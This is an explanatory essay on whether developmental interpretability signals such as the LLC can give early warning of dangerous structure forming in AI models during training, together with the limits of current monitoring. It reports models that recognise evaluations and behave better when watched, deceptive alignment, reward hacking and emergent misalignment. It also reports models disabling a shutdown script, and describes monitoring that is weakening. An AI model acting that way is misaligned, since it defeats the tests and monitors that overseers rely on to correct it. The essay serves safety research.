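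Resolution expects that outside organisations may need strong security before companies will share frontier models with them. Even then, others may also have a say in who gets access. Resolution acknowledges that working inside a company would make it easier to see models and training runs, but it has stayed independent so that it can speak out if alignment proves difficult and pursue a wider range of approaches. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises computing power for small and medium-sized experiments but rules out large training runs, so Resolution will still depend on developers for checkpoints of frontier models.

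## Can developmental measurements warn of dangerous structure?

There is no published case yet of a developmental measurement predicting a dangerous change in advance. Early warning is possible in principle, because some structures have formed inside networks before the matching ability appeared in behaviour. But researchers found nearly all of these cases by looking back over finished training runs.

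In the 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues had the modest aim of finding out when and where a network changes, so that evaluators and interpretability researchers know which checkpoints to examine. They also described a more ambitious ideal, in which developers would detect a transition as it happened, work out what was forming, and step in to "prevent the formation of misaligned values or dangerous capabilities", or abort the run if that failed.

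### Why behaviour may not be enough

A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims can behave just like an aligned model during training and then act differently once deployed. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives this as a reason to study internal structure. Two models can also reach the same training loss in different ways, so the loss can't distinguish them either.

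Behavioural tests are less informative when a model recognises them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at noticing tests. When Anthropic then weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda and colleagues describe this case in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025.

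The problem persists. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

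The LLC seems to avoid this problem, because researchers compute it from the loss on ordinary text, with no staged situation for the model to recognise. However, it reflects only weights that affect predictions on that text, so a mechanism that is inactive there adds nothing to the LLC, even if it might be dangerous on other inputs.

### Four conditions for a useful alarm

Developers could act on an alarm during training if it met four conditions:

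- It comes before the harmful behaviour.
- It rarely goes off when nothing is wrong.
- It indicates what has changed.
- It works while the model is still training.

### Does the signal come before the behaviour?

The clearest example comes from grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that had learned modular addition and found that they used an algorithm based on trigonometric identities. The researchers then designed progress measures, numbers that rise as a particular mechanism forms, and applied them to checkpoints from earlier in training. The algorithm had been growing steadily while accuracy on new problems was still near chance. Accuracy jumped only once the algorithm was complete and the network was discarding its memorised answers.

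Similar cases occur in language models. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge began to improve quickly. In the two-layer transformer, the heads of the induction circuit began to compose at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads took shape.

All these researchers knew what to look for because they had studied the finished mechanism, which isn't possible for a new kind of danger. A measure from an earlier training run might help if the same structure formed again, but networks trained with different seeds often use different components for the same task.

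The length of the warning also depends on the behavioural test it is compared with. Fine-tuning a model briefly on a task can bring out an ability that ordinary testing would miss. Barez and colleagues describe a method that measures how this effect grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. The method uses only small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. An internal signal should have to give earlier warning than tests like this, not just earlier warning than ordinary benchmarks.

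### How often would the alarm be right?

An alarm for rare events can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time it goes off. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one structural change in 1,000 is dangerous. The alarm detects 95% of the dangerous changes and also goes off for 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
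| Dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. For half the alarms to be correct, the alarm would have to go off for only about 0.1% of harmless changes.

Such an alarm could still serve the modest aim, because a change that sets it off is about 19 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one. Aborting an expensive training run on a 2% chance of danger would be much harder to justify. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27% if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two measurements from the same sampler probably wouldn't have independent errors.

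No one has measured these error rates for the LLC or for susceptibilities. The nearest figure is for a different kind of predictor that Barez and colleagues describe. It forecasts reward hacking during training on human feedback, using signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, so it scores a randomly chosen case of future reward hacking higher than a randomly chosen other case 82% of the time.

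That is well above chance but far from the accuracy in the example. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises false alarms for 5% of non-cases would catch about 36% of cases. Catching 95% of cases would raise false alarms for about 64% of non-cases.

Developmental measurements have also shown transitions that were probably not real. The fall in the LLC during the small transformer's third stage may depend on the sampler's settings, and a faulty Pythia-1B checkpoint creates a false jump.

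### Does the alarm show what has changed?

A change in the whole-model LLC doesn't identify the structure behind it. In the two-layer transformer, researchers needed many other measurements to find out what each stage involved, and taking that many is manageable only for a small model. In Pythia-1B, a local measure of complexity barely tracked how important each component of a known circuit was.

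Measurements designed for one trait are much easier to interpret. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal vectors corresponding to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers can extract it automatically from a description of the trait. Barez and colleagues report that movement along these vectors during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. Pushing the model along a trait's vector during fine-tuning can also limit how much of that trait it acquires.

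Persona vectors can show which trait is changing, but someone has to think of the trait first. The whole-model LLC might react to a change that nobody expected, without revealing what it is.

### Can it work while the model is training?

Computing time is not the main obstacle for the whole-model LLC, though it can be for measurements of every component.

Timing is a harder problem. Hoogland and colleagues found stage boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the whole run, including checkpoints from after each boundary. A developer watching a live run has only the checkpoints saved so far. When the curve flattens, the developer may need many more training steps to tell whether a new stage has begun, and by then the structure may already have formed.

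The developer also needs to know how to respond to a warning. Barez and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what range is acceptable for a chosen quantity and what to do if it leaves that range. The developer then monitors the quantity, intervenes if it leaves the range, and tests whether the unwanted structure returns. They found no published system that does all of this at scale. Work on persona vectors comes closest, but only for fine-tuning.

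Repeated rollbacks create a further risk. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a dangerous structure forms every time training restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and that the alarm has a 5% chance of missing it each time. If the developer keeps restarting until the alarm stays silent, the chance that the alarm will have missed the structure exceeds 50% by the 14th attempt. Changing the data or the training method before restarting would help only if it removed the cause of the structure.

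### Dangers without a visible transition

Dangerous traits might grow gradually, with no sudden change to detect. One reply, from the discussion of the 2023 agenda, is that gradual changes are less worrying because people can see where a model is heading and have time to respond, whereas sudden changes can't be predicted by extrapolating from earlier trends. This is a good reason to give transitions priority, but it assumes that people can see the gradual changes, which a model that recognises tests might hide.

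Gradual growth inside the network can make a warning easier, as it did in grokking. But a method that detects only plateaus and sudden changes could miss this growth.

Vanessa Kosoy thinks generalisation deserves more attention than transitions. A model could learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere without any sudden change in its structure, so watching for transitions could miss it. Until someone links Bayesian learning to SGD, developers also can't use a predicted transition in the posterior to work out when a change will happen in training.

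Some dangerous behaviour may not require a new circuit. Emergent misalignment can appear after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, perhaps because the model starts using existing abilities differently. Tracking existing features can still help. Barez and colleagues cite work in which features linked to a misaligned persona sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. Another study they cite used a model's internal vectors to predict, before fine-tuning, how aligned the model would be afterwards.

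A dangerous structure may also be too small to affect a measurement of the whole network. Finer measurements partly answer this objection. Timaeus presents whole-model LLCs, refined LLCs and susceptibilities as steadily increasing in resolution. Refined LLCs revealed the multigram circuit, and susceptibilities showed changes in attention heads that did not show up in the whole-model LLC.

Higher resolution also means more chances for a false alarm. Pythia-1B has 144 attention heads and MLPs in total. If the measurement for each one had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about seven false alarms per checkpoint on average, even if nothing were wrong. Lowering that rate would make small changes easier to miss.

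### Should researchers try simpler methods first?

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers should judge methods by how well they perform on concrete safety-related tasks. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or training a probe, and developing complex ones only if these fail. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a single direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best. Sparse autoencoders, which had received far more research effort, did not do better.

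In another example, models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like resistance to being switched off. Researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues also hold work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the findings may not carry over to frontier models. Much of the evidence for developmental interpretability comes from these small models. But Nanda and colleagues don't reject the theory, and say they would welcome a complex method based on SLT if it verifiably worked.

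Critics worry that this approach will discourage basic science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone knows how they will be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to fully understand neural networks, partly because a full understanding would help researchers tell what is really happening in a model. Timaeus acknowledged in early 2025 that its scientific results didn't yet show a benefit for safety.

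Developers can sometimes prevent a known danger without a warning from developmental measurements. In the Deep Ignorance project, researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. According to Barez and colleagues, the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Warnings are more useful for dangers that no one knows how to filter out.

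### What developers monitor now

Developers mostly look for bad behaviour as it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that combines activation probes, a reviewing model, automated investigations and a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests and adversarial audits alongside this kind of monitoring. Anthropic also monitors its models during training.

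When a monitor flags an action, investigators can usually read what the model did, so the alarm is easier to interpret than a change in the LLC. But the monitor can respond only after the model has started to misbehave, unless a probe detects an earlier internal sign. Monitoring may also become less reliable as models change. The AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

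Developmental measurements could be most useful for deciding which checkpoints need a closer look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that dangerous tendencies will change suddenly with scale. A measurement that reliably flagged such changes would help, even if other methods were needed to explain them.

Researchers could test this by training many models and secretly giving some a harmful trait. A separate team would fix its measurements and alarm thresholds in advance, follow all the runs as they happened, and report each alarm before seeing any behavioural results. Other teams would use probes and ordinary tests on the same checkpoints. Researchers have run a similar blind exercise on a finished model with a hidden goal, but no one has published a version that follows models through training.
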